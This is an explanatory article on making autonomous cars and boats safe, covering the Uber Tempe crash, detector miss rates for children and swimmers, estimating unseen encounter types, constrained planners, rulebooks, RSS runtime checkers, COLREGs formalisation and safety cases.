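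Even after three seconds of confusion, a correct prediction would have left the car enough room to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact it was about 48 metres away, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly its software could brake. At 1.2 seconds before impact it had about 22 metres left.

By then only emergency braking could have prevented the collision. In an emergency, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second to check for a false alarm and give the operator time to take over. If the collision was unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

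Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The investigators also found that Uber's design took no account of people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. The software assigned such people no goal. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross if it continuously recognised them as pedestrians, but it never recognised Herzberg as one. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so Uber probably had recordings of the behaviour it had not designed for.

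The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it no longer suppressed braking. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the newer software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's simulation of a crash it already knew about. The accident is more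 than eight years old and doesn't show how well current robotaxis recognise somebody pushing a bicycle.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight published camera detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They labelled pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for the one American dataset. They kept only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so these people were fairly easy to detect.

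| Average share missed | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The most accurate ones missed fewer of both, but the relative gap between the two groups was larger. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a fivefold difference, while PRNet missed 44.7% and 61.3%.

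The images contained 19,524 adults but only 591 children, and the night figure is based on about 70 children. Li and colleagues suggest that children may also be harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. If so, adding more pictures of children to the training data would close only part of the gap in detection between children and adults.

Skin tone made almost no difference on average: the detectors missed 29.7% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 30.2% of lighter-skinned ones. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light. The evidence is mixed, but any gap seems much smaller than the one for age.

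Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities and found that detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs together or were side-on to the camera, as people crossing in front of a car usually are. Hidden legs had the largest effect. With a threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was 32 percentage points higher for people whose left ankle was hidden, and that of the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, was 9 points higher. Detectors probably don't rely on the ankle itself, since a hidden ankle often means that a parked car hides much of the person.

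The evidence on wheelchair users is mostly about what detectors can learn. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes and trained seven detectors on the footage. The best average precision was 72.2 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without aids and 14.0 for cane users. The detectors mostly confused cane users with other pedestrians, so a car would still detect a person but might overestimate their walking speed.

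These scores are probably optimistic. The volunteers were graduate students who do not use mobility aids, and they shared three wheelchairs in one car park on one day. The camera was on a 4-metre pole, well above the height of a car's cameras. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on one set of wheelchair images and tested them on 467 others. The networks did well on clear images and worse on strongly blurred ones. Neither study measured how often a detector that has never trained on wheelchairs misses the person entirely, which matters most for safety.

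### How much does lidar help?

None of these studies tested a commercial system. Many commercial cars also carry lidar, which does not need daylight. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same nuScenes scenes. Of the pedestrians, both detectors found 28.4%, only the camera detector found 13.7%, only the lidar detector found 20.8%, and neither found 37.1%.

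Adding lidar raised the share of pedestrians found from 42% to 63%. Both detectors missed the remaining 37%, compared with about 29% if they had failed independently, because a van that hides a person from the camera usually hides them from the lidar too. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) similarly reports that combining the two sensors helps considerably with vehicles but only marginally with pedestrians.

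Cao and colleagues counted a person as found only if the detector's box overlapped the true position enough, and many of the misses were far away, so the 37% does not mean that a car would drive into a third of the people it meets. Among all kinds of object, both detectors missed 5.2% within 10 metres and 58.3% beyond 50 metres.

A car also gets many chances to detect somebody as it approaches. If a detector missed a child in 44% of images and each image were an independent chance, the probability of missing the child in ten images in a row would be about 1 in 3,700. But misses are not independent, because a child who is small and half hidden in one image is still small and half hidden a tenth of a second later. Commercial systems may also have more sensors and far more training data, so they probably detect children better than the detectors in these studies, but the studies cannot show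 by how much.

### Swimmers, kayaks and floating objects

Public data for boats is much scarcer. LaRS, a dataset filmed from boats, has 2,605 labelled training images. Its categories for moving obstacles are boat or ship, buoy, row boat, swimmer, animal, paddle board, float and other. Kayaks and sculls have no category of their own, so labellers would have to put them in another one.

Other datasets leave out more. *WUTDet* (2026), a collection of about 100,000 images filmed from a working vessel, labels every target as a ship. SeaDronesSee has thousands of pictures of swimmers, with and without life jackets, but *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) notes that drones took them, many from over 200 metres up. A swimmer seen from above is surrounded by water, whereas from a boat only the head shows, near the horizon and often behind a wave.

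One task in the 2025 MaCVi contest, a yearly competition in maritime computer vision, was to divide each LaRS image into water, sky and obstacles (Kiefer, Žust et al., 2025, *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*). The winner found 88.0% of moving obstacles, and 18.4% of the obstacles it reported were false alarms. It scored 98.3 out of 100 for classifying the image area correctly, but that score is a poor measure of safety because a distant swimmer covers so few pixels that missing them barely changes it.

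This task has one advantage for kayakers. The software treats anything that is neither water nor sky as an obstacle, so it does not need to recognise kayaks.

Software that must also separate and name the obstacles does much worse. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 95.8 for water, sky and fixed obstacles but 37.7 for moving ones. A specialised method from the organisers reached 43.0. Detection rates were lowest for the smallest obstacles, which were the most numerous. These scores average over very different objects, so they do not show how well the software finds swimmers.

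Broader training data seems to help with unfamiliar conditions. The winner used a network already trained on a very large collection of general images, and it beat the specialised method in rain, fog, overexposed scenes, heavy reflections and night scenes.

A separate night contest used thermal cameras. Its 704 training images had labels only for vessels and navigational objects, so the results do not cover swimmers. The winning entry scored 48.7, compared with 31.4 for the organisers' basic detector, but it took roughly 100 seconds per image, while the basic detector handled about 32 images a second. The water taxi *Solgenia* would travel about 220 metres in 100 seconds.

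Size is a problem because swimmers take up very few pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 70-degree view, a swimmer's head 25 centimetres across is about 7 pixels wide at 50 metres and about 3 at 100 metres. Swimmers are tiny in drone images too. In the version of SeaDronesSee that *MITE-Net* (2026) relabelled, the most common size is below 256 pixels in area, equivalent to a square of 16 by 16.

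Waves sometimes hide a low object, which can make the tracking software drop it. Glare washes out parts of the image, and reflections create shapes that resemble objects. In *CANSURF*, Aljundi, Elemam and Moosa (2026) studied these problems with floating drinks cans. A detector trained on their images, filmed from near the water, scored 12 times better than one trained on generic datasets. They expanded about 7,300 original images to about 57,000 by altering copies, which adds variety in lighting but no new cans.

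### Estimating what the data has not covered

Nobody can list every encounter that is missing from a log, but it is possible to estimate how often one will turn up. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, which Good published in 1953. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives the rule:

P(next encounter is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / n

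The chance that a boat's next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds it has logged exactly once divided by the total number of encounters it has logged. If a boat has logged 10,000 encounters and 25 kinds appear once, that chance is about 25 / 10,000 = 0.25%. With that record, a water taxi that meets 50 other river users a day would at first meet a new kind about every eight days.

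The rule works because each logged encounter can be treated as if it were the next one. If an encounter's kind appears only once in the log, removing that encounter leaves no other example of its kind. This is true of 25 of the 10,000 encounters.

A kind that a detector has met once or twice may be almost as dangerous as one it has never met. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the rule to such cases. Suppose that, besides the 25 kinds seen once, 15 appeared twice and 10 appeared three times. The chance that the next encounter is of a kind seen at most twice so far is about

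(1 × 25 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.85%

The estimate assumes that future encounters will follow the same pattern as the logged ones, so a log from May to September is a poor guide to November. The estimate also depends on how finely the operator sorts encounters. Merging kayaks, sculls and canoes into "small boat" reduces the number of kinds seen only once, which lowers the estimate without making the boat any better prepared. A log built from the boat's own detections omits everyone the detector missed, so somebody has to review the raw recordings.

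The rule gives only the total probability of new kinds, not what they are or how badly an encounter with one might end. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives a way to set an upper limit on the probability of each named kind. If none of 100 named kinds has appeared in 10,000 encounters, an operator can be 95% confident that every one of them makes up less than about 0.08% of encounters. At 50 encounters a day, any one of those kinds could still appear about once every 26 days.

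### Filling the gaps

Before a boat's first trip, local people can name many of the kinds of encounter it will have. Rowing clubs, harbour staff, anglers and swimming groups know who uses the water, where and at what hours, and the rowing routes in Baltimore were already online. An operator can use this knowledge to list likely encounters, then check whether the detector's categories cover each one, how many labelled examples exist, and whether the boat detects it in a staged trial. This takes little effort compared with recording thousands more hours, and it covers rare events that may not appear in a log for years.

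Simulation can supply examples that are dangerous or expensive to film. Researchers have built simulated streets with wheelchair and cane users, though Liu and colleagues caution that simulated data often lacks the complexity of real scenes. A simpler method is to paste rare objects from one recording into others. According to Ma and colleagues, this works well for categories with a moderate number of examples, such as bicycles, but helps little with pushchairs and debris. The detector sees the same few pushchairs in new scenes, so it does not learn what other pushchairs look like.

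Detectors for unknown obstacles are meant to work without examples of them. *DDStereo* (2026) distinguishes two approaches, one of which is *open-vocabulary* detection. An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a text prompt names, so an engineer can add "kayak" without labelling any pictures, but someone still has to think of including kayaks. Many of these detectors also work on flat images, and a vehicle needs to know how far away the object is.

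An *open-set* detector instead reports any object it cannot match to a known category as unknown. This helps with objects nobody thought to list, but it is hard to do well. *DriveOSS* (2026) trained such systems on scenes with only known objects and tested them on scenes that also contained unknown ones. The recordings included night, rain and snow, and unseen objects remained a major challenge. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) adds that methods that locate objects in three dimensions lag well behind those that work on flat images.

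Once a vehicle detects an unknown object, its planner needs to predict the object's path from its observed movement and leave extra room around it. Uber's software in Tempe classified Herzberg as an unknown object several times, but then assumed that she was not moving.

### What more data cannot fix

More training examples cannot help with a harm that the objective leaves out, such as drenching pedestrians at a bus stop. Another 50,000 trips through Tempe would not have corrected a design that did not account for people crossing there.

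Adding data can also add mistakes. In the MaCVi night contest, the third-placed team's largest single improvement came from correcting inconsistent wind turbine labels in its existing images. Data also goes out of date. If a new type of board becomes popular next summer, no existing dataset will include it.

Training cannot help a camera detect a swimmer hidden behind a wave, and it may not be possible to recognise a swimmer from three pixels. A boat that can recognise a swimmer only within 50 metres has about 16 seconds to react at 6 knots, but about 5 seconds at 20 knots. Slowing down where people swim may protect them more than a better detector would.

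## How are safety limits built into the planner?

Even when a boat detects a swimmer, its planner may pass close by if the objective heavily penalises a wide detour. Raising the penalty for passing close helps only if the designer guesses a number that is high enough. Designers can instead state how much harm is acceptable and let an algorithm find the penalty, or rank the rules so that the planner never breaks an important one to save time. They can also put a separate checker between the planner and the controls, or penalise any change to the surroundings.

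### Raising the penalty until the boat meets a limit

In the bay crossing, every penalty below 6,000 minutes sent the boat through the bathers. With *constrained optimisation*, the designer names a limit, such as one collision in 100,000 crossings, and an algorithm searches for the penalty that enforces it. The planner minimises

travel time + λ × probability of a collision

where λ, which mathematicians call a *Lagrange multiplier*, is the current penalty in minutes. After each batch of trips, the algorithm updates it:

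new λ = old λ + step × (collisions in the batch − collisions the limit allows)

The penalty rises while the boat exceeds the limit and falls while it stays within it, though never below zero.

Suppose a batch is 1,000 simulated crossings and the step is 1,000 minutes. On the short route the boat hits one person per batch on average, and the limit is 0.01. The penalty therefore rises by 990 minutes per batch. After seven batches it has passed 6,000 minutes, and the planner switches to the long route. There are no more collisions, so the penalty falls by 10 minutes per batch.

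After 94 batches the penalty drops below 6,000 again, and the boat takes the short route through the bathers for one batch. This cycle repeats, so the boat takes the short route in one batch out of every 100. It causes one collision in 100,000 crossings, as the designer asked, but the people who swim during those batches bear all the risk. A designer can prevent this by fixing the penalty safely above 6,000 once training ends.

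The algorithm also needs collisions to learn from. In this example, the boat has about seven before it first changes route. The algorithm therefore has to learn in a simulator, and if the simulated swimmers are easier to avoid than real ones, the penalty will be too low. The seagrass needs its own limit and multiplier. Someone still has to decide that one collision in 100,000 crossings is acceptable, although that is an easier question for a harbour authority than how many minutes a collision is worth.

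### Ranking the rules

If a strict priority ordering ranks avoiding harm above saving time, the planner cannot accept more harm to save any amount of time. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a *rulebook*, a set of ranked rules. Each rule has a score for how badly a plan breaks it, so the planner can compare plans when it cannot obey every rule.

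The planner compares two plans on the most important rule that either one breaks. It chooses the plan with the lower violation score on that rule and uses less important rules only to break ties. In an example from *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), two plans break rules of the same rank, with worst scores of 0.1 and 0.4. The planner chooses the first plan, however badly it does on less important rules.

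Ranking the rules removes the fault that made a car score better by driving into a fallen tree than by waiting. If avoiding collisions ranks above arriving on time, no delay is long enough to justify the crash. But if keeping to the lane also ranks above arriving on time, the car will wait behind the tree for as long as it is there, even if the oncoming lane is empty. If the designer reverses those two rules, the car will cross the line whenever that saves even a second. The designer has to write an exception into the lane rule, for instance by counting no violation when the car passes an obstacle and the other lane is clear.

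Every trip carries some risk of hitting somebody, so a boat whose top-ranked rule is to minimise that risk will never leave the dock. Designers can treat all risks below some threshold as equal, but choosing the threshold means deciding how much risk a trip is worth, which the ranking was meant to avoid.

A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with six rules in which neither of the top two outranks the other. This is a fair way to record that people have not agreed on an order, but the vehicle still has to act, and a programmer's default may end up deciding which rule takes priority. Researchers are still working on the approach. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines strict priorities with signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must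 hold over time.

### A checker between the planner and the controls

A *runtime checker* tests each action the planner proposes against a safety condition that it can calculate at that moment, and replaces any action that fails. The planner can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the checker is simple enough to analyse.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides the best-known conditions for cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The model starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where you cannot see, and prevent a crash if you can without causing another. A checker uses the RSS distances as a limit, whereas Abouelazm and colleagues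 turned them into a penalty.

The minimum safe distance to a person standing in the road follows from the worst thing the car might do before it reacts. Suppose it is travelling at speed v and takes a time ρ to respond. At worst it spends that time accelerating at a rate a, so it covers

vρ + ½aρ²

and reaches a speed of v + aρ. If it then brakes at a rate b, it needs a further

(v + aρ)² / 2b

to stop. The minimum distance is the sum of the two. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the car covers 5.25 metres before it brakes and 15.1 metres while braking, or 20.4 metres in total.

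The person may also start walking towards the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a standing pedestrian 50 centimetres for this, assuming half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s² and then an equally sharp stop. The car should therefore start responding at least 20.9 metres away.

The same formula shows how much more room a boat needs. The table assumes that a boat takes two seconds to respond and slows at 0.3 m/s².

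| Vehicle | Speed | Acceleration during the response | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 20.4 m |
| Boat | 3.1 m/s (6 knots) | None | 22 m |
| Boat | 3.1 m/s (6 knots) | 0.3 m/s² | 30 m |
| Boat | 10.3 m/s (20 knots) | None | 197 m |

At 6 knots, a boat needs slightly more room to stop than a car going three times as fast. The last figure is probably too high for a light boat that skims the surface, because such a boat slows quickly when the driver cuts the power, but it would suit a heavier one.

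A checker can also use the stopping-distance formula to calculate a maximum speed from the distance at which the boat can recognise a hazard. If a boat can recognise a swimmer only within 50 metres, it can stop in time only at speeds below about 4.9 m/s (9.5 knots). With this limit, the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh travel time against a swimmer's safety.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains why a check made now can guarantee safety later. When one car follows another, the gap between them is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. If the cars are far enough apart now to leave a gap at the end, they cannot collide in between. The checker therefore only has to keep recalculating one distance and start braking when the actual gap shrinks to it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the distances for cars driving in the same direction and towards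 each other as theorems, as part of a formal verification of the model.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about how other people behave. The formula for the following distance subtracts the distance the car in front needs to stop in an emergency. At 30 m/s, if the car in front can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the car behind must stay 79 metres back. If the car in front could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 135 metres, which would cut the lane's capacity from about 1,300 cars an hour to about 770. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between a sound model and a useful one, and want regulators to set the assumed values.

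RSS also assigns blame for collisions. Suppose a car approaches a crossing on green while a pedestrian waits at a red light. Under RSS, the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If they step out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them, though it must still brake or swerve if that would prevent the collision without causing another. A car can therefore follow RSS and still hit a child who misread the light.

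### Penalising change itself

Limits and rankings cover only what a designer has thought of. A general penalty for changing the environment would also cover the rest. Measured from the starting state, such a penalty would also count changes that other people make, so it is better to compare the world after the trip with the world as it would have been if the vehicle had not made it:

travel time + μ × difference between the two worlds

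where μ is the price of a unit of change. In the bay, other boats' damage to the seabed appears in both worlds and cancels out. The channel that this boat cuts through the seagrass appears in only one of them. If the propeller destroys a strip 30 centimetres wide and 200 metres long, the damage is 60 square metres. The short route saves six minutes, so the planner will avoid the meadow once the price exceeds six seconds per square metre.

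The designer can get this result without mentioning seagrass, but the comparison must include the state of the seabed. The measure also has to weigh different changes against one another. Moving ten passengers across the bay is probably the largest change the boat makes. If the measure penalises every change equally and heavily, the best plan is to leave the passengers where they are. The designer can exempt moving the passengers, then the noise of docking and the ripples on the beach, but eventually this replaces the list of harmful changes with a list of harmless ones.

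Defining what would have happened without the vehicle is also hard. A boat at the dock can do nothing by staying there, but a car that does nothing halfway round a bend will leave the road, so the comparison needs a safe default such as pulling over. None of the maritime experiments described below used a penalty of this kind. For a meadow that is already on the chart, a closed area is simpler and does not depend on the size of a penalty.

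### Turning the COLREGs into conditions that software can check

The COLREGs describe three kinds of encounter between power-driven vessels that may collide. When two vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When they cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it is passing. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work by Krasowski and Althoff to write these rules in signal temporal logic, so that software can check whether a recorded or planned trip follows them.

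| Encounter | Where the other vessel is | Which way it is heading | Required turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Almost directly ahead | Towards you | At least 20° to starboard |
| Crossing | On your starboard side | Across your path | At least 20° to starboard |
| Overtaking | Ahead, and slower | Roughly the same way | At least 20° to either side |

The software also checks whether the vessels are on course to come too close. It draws a circle with a radius of 900 metres around each vessel and calculates whether the circles would overlap within seven minutes if both kept their course and speed. If so, and if the encounter lasts for 60 seconds, the vessel has 75 seconds to make the turn and 150 seconds to remove the risk of collision. Each test produces a number that measures how close the vessel came to breaking the rule, so a training program can distinguish narrowly following the rule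 from following it comfortably.

Researchers choose several of these numbers themselves because the COLREGs don't supply them. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, note that the regulations give no angle for a head-on encounter, and that some studies use 5 degrees on either side and others 15. If two ships meet 10 degrees off a head-on course, software using 15 degrees treats the encounter as head-on, in which both ships must turn, while software using 5 degrees treats it as a crossing, in which one must hold its course. If the ships use different angles, one may rely on a turn that the other doesn't make. The COLREGs tell a vessel in doubt to assume that the encounter is head-on, but software with a fixed threshold has no category for doubtful cases.

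Other parts of the COLREGs are harder to convert because mariners apply them by judgement. They require a safe speed, action in ample time and due regard for good seamanship, and they allow a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A programmer can replace "ample time" with 75 seconds, but that will be too long in some places and too short in others. If each ship is surrounded by a circle with a radius of 900 metres, two ships count as too close when they are 1.8 km apart. This is reasonable on the open sea but useless for *Solgenia*, whose river crossing is about 100 metres long.

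The three rules also leave out many of the people a boat might hit, because rowing boats and kayaks are not power-driven and swimmers are not vessels. A boat could pass every test in the table and still run over a swimmer, so it needs a separate limit that applies to anything in the water.

Crowded water causes a different problem, because the rules deal with two vessels at a time. Müller and colleagues give the example of a ship that must hold its course because another ship is overtaking it, but must also turn because a third is crossing from starboard. Whatever it does, it breaks one of the rules. They limited their experiments to two vessels for this reason, and say that researchers first need a set of rules that several vessels can all obey at once.

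### Training on the encounters that go wrong

Müller and colleagues used the formal rules to train a simulated ship by reinforcement learning. Dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary traffic, so a ship that trains on random encounters gets little practice at them. At intervals during training, they therefore searched for movements of the other vessel that would make the ship break a rule. The other vessel had to obey the rules, so any violation was the ship's fault. They added these encounters to a pool of 1,024, on which the ship then trained.

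The study compared three versions of the search with ordinary training on random encounters. It trained each method ten times and tested the results on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 difficult ones from the searches.

| | Ordinary training | Training on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the rules, random scenarios | 78% | 89–90% |
| Obeyed the rules, difficult scenarios | 36% | 72–73% |
| Reached the goal, random scenarios | 75% | 44–47% |

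The first two rows count only scenarios in which a rule applied. When the other scenarios are included, all the methods score about the same on the random set, roughly 96%. A ship advertised as 96% compliant with the COLREGs might therefore break them in one out of five encounters where a rule applies.

The better-behaved ships reached their goal in fewer than half of the random scenarios. Some may only have been late, because the goal was roughly 8 to 12 km away and the simulation lasted 20 minutes. Covering 12 km in that time requires an average of 10 m/s, the top of the speed range that the reward favoured, so a wide detour could make a ship run out of time. Still, a ferry company would not accept this result, and the ships continued to break the rules in at least a tenth of encounters. Training only penalised violations, so nothing prevented them. Müller and colleagues suggest adding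 a checker with a safe fallback.

### Hard limits on simulated and real boats

Patil and colleagues made the COLREGs hard limits and also accounted for shallow water, which collision-avoidance research often neglects. Their software excludes any velocity that would lead to a collision with a nearby ship or break the COLREGs, so a ship that must pass to starboard cannot pass to port. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the ship's preferred one.

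The software treats shallows as stationary obstacles and covers each with a few circles, which are quick to calculate with. In two examples, the circles covered 30% and 33% more area than the shallows. A finer grid reduced the excess to 25% and 23%. The extra margin is harmless in open water but could close off a narrow channel that is deep enough to use.

In a simulation with one oncoming ship, the vessel stayed at least 552 metres away. With a second ship crossing from starboard, it stayed at least 597 metres away. It travelled about 7.8 km to reach a goal 7 km away, about 12% further than the straight line, and each decision took less than 6 milliseconds. These two scenarios show that the calculation works and is fast, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail.

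In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a learned planner on a real 17-ton vessel. The planner chooses one of 18 headings every second. Before each choice, a checker blocks any heading that would soon lead to a collision with a ship or take the vessel across a coastline. They trained the planner entirely in simulation, adding random currents and small random errors so that it would not depend on the simulator being exact.

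The planner with a checker was compared in simulation with learned planners that had safety penalties or rewards but no checker, and with a conventional method that uses only geometry.

| Share of trips completed | Coastline | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner with checker | 93% | 90% |
| Learned planner, COLREGs in the reward | 83% | 77% |
| Learned planner, collision geometry in the reward | 77% | 47% |
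| Geometric method alone | 70% | 67% |

The percentages come from only ten test trips per scenario, apparently for each of three trained copies of the learned planners, so small differences could easily be due to chance. The difference in the port scenario is large enough to suggest that blocking unsafe headings works better than penalising them.

At sea, the vessel travelled at 10 knots and completed its trips without a collision. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only in its software, which received the positions of real ships from their AIS broadcasts, and an operator on board could take over. The trips tested steering in real wind and current, but not the detection of objects that do not broadcast.

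Cui and colleagues also tried a version whose planner had no memory of recent movements. It steered erratically and collided, even though the checker was running. The checker assumed that the vessel would move in a straight line along its chosen heading, but a 17-ton vessel does not, because of its momentum. A safety limit can therefore fail if it relies on an inaccurate model of how the vessel moves.

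In *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested how well learned boat planners perform when tracking software overestimates the accuracy of its measurements. In a simulated area of 32 by 32 metres, a 2-metre boat had to get past three to six other vessels. For three seconds on each trip, the measurements of the other vessels were two seconds old and had errors ten times larger than usual, while the tracking software still assumed normal accuracy. A planner that had learned to give less weight to unreliable measurements completed 91% of its trips, compared with 80% for a standard learned planner.

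An added checker makes the smallest change needed to keep a proposed action safe. It enlarges the danger zone around a vessel when that vessel's position is uncertain. Because it accounts for the boat's ability to brake or turn, it allows some courses that a simpler checker would forbid. The tests covered 200 scenarios for each number of vessels from three to ten.

| | Trips completed, 3 to 10 vessels | Average speed |
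|---|---|---|
| No checker | 83.6% | 1.18 m/s |
| Standard checker | 88.0% | 1.17 m/s |
| New checker | 93.6% | 1.17 m/s |

The new checker prevented more collisions than the standard one and barely slowed the boat. With ten vessels it completed 82% of trips, against 68.5% for the standard checker. Compliance with the COLREGs, the maritime traffic rules, rose only from 49% to 52%, because the software treats those rules as a preference and the distance to other vessels as the limit. The other vessels all moved in straight lines at constant speed, which makes them easier to avoid than real ones.

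### Do limits solve the problem?

A limit that rules out routes through the bathers completely stops the planner from choosing one to save time. But designers still need to consider the objective, and they should not replace every penalty with a limit.

A safety checker can keep its distance only from what the perception system reports, so it can't calculate a distance to a swimmer the cameras miss. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg's position but predicted her movement wrongly, and even a perfect distance formula would have used that wrong prediction.

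A planner's safety limit can also cover places hidden from the sensors. If a child could step out from behind a parked car 10 metres ahead, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula allows a speed of about 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that assuming the worst about every hidden place would make driving unnaturally defensive, so the designer has to decide which hazards are reasonable to expect. This use of the limit doesn't protect a child whom the camera captures but the detector fails to recognise, so the limit and the detector need separate tests.

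A limit may also leave the vehicle with no permitted action. On the road, RSS mostly avoids this because the usual response to danger is to brake. If three other cars each require a different amount of braking, the hardest braking satisfies all three. The COLREGs can require a vessel to turn and hold its course at the same time, and no action satisfies both requirements.

The maritime planners differ in what they do when no safe action remains. Patil and colleagues' planner stops the ship, which takes time and may leave it in the path of others. In a current of 0.7 metres per second, like the one *Solgenia* met on the Rhine, a boat that cut its power would drift 42 metres in a minute. The published procedure for the 17-ton vessel has no step for when the checker blocks all 18 headings. In Zhang and colleagues' densest example, the standard checker ran out of safe corrections after 2.7 seconds,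 and the boat collided 1.2 seconds later.

The new checker can relax its limits in dense traffic, with a penalty in the score for doing so. This is a sensible way to choose the least bad action, but it turns the limit back into a penalty just when the danger is greatest. The safety proof covers only one other vessel and assumes that a safe action always exists. It is better to keep the boat out of such situations by slowing it down early or not sending it into water too busy for it.

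Over-caution is the other common complaint. A car that changed lanes only when nobody behind would have to slow down could wait a very long time in heavy traffic and block the cars behind it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that rule. A vehicle that stops unexpectedly can also cause a collision. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that much over-caution is avoidable, since a checker that accounted for what the boat could do restricted it less and prevented more collisions. Müller and colleagues' results suggest that some will remain, since their ships obeyed the rules more often but arrived much less often.

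Too much caution can also leave the vehicle unprotected, because people switch off safeguards that get in the way, as the test team did in Baltimore.

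## How is a self-driving car shown to be safe enough for public roads?

Developers test self-driving cars in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads, then combine the results in a written argument called a *safety case*. The quality of this argument matters a lot because no company can drive enough miles before release to measure how often its cars would kill somebody. Some countries require an outside authority to accept the safety case before the cars go on sale, but the United States federal government does not.

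### A safety case for children near schools

According to *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024), a safety case has three parts: claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. The developer divides each claim into sub-claims until evidence supports each one directly. For road vehicles, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, according to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025). The argument must therefore address the remaining risk, and it holds only in a stated context.

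Suppose a company wants to claim that its robotaxi yields to children near schools. It first has to define what that means, for example that within 200 metres of a school the car will slow or stop for any child who is crossing or about to cross. Part of its safety case might then look like this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car knows when it is near a school | A map checked against the official list of schools | A new school, or a side gate missing from the map |
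| It detects children in time | Share of children missed in recordings from the same streets, by distance and light | Too few recordings of small children at dusk |
| It expects a child to step out | Predicted paths compared with the paths children took | A child running after a ball, if the recorded children were all walking |
| It drives slowly enough to stop | Braking tests on wet and dry tracks, and speed logs from school streets | Ice, worn brakes, or a parked van closer to the car's path than in the tests |

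The last column lists *defeaters*, facts that would make a sub-claim false or unsupported, so that the developer knows what to look for. For example, the detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children more often than adults, so a miss rate for pedestrians in general would be weak evidence for the second row.

The company also has to argue that the four sub-claims together are enough. If each fails in at most one encounter out of 10,000, the car fails to yield in at most four out of 10,000, whether or not the failures coincide. A fleet that met 5,000 children a day near schools could then fail to yield twice a day. Most of these failures would probably hurt nobody, because the child would wait or the car would brake late but in time. The company would have to estimate how many would hurt someone and explain why that risk is reasonable.

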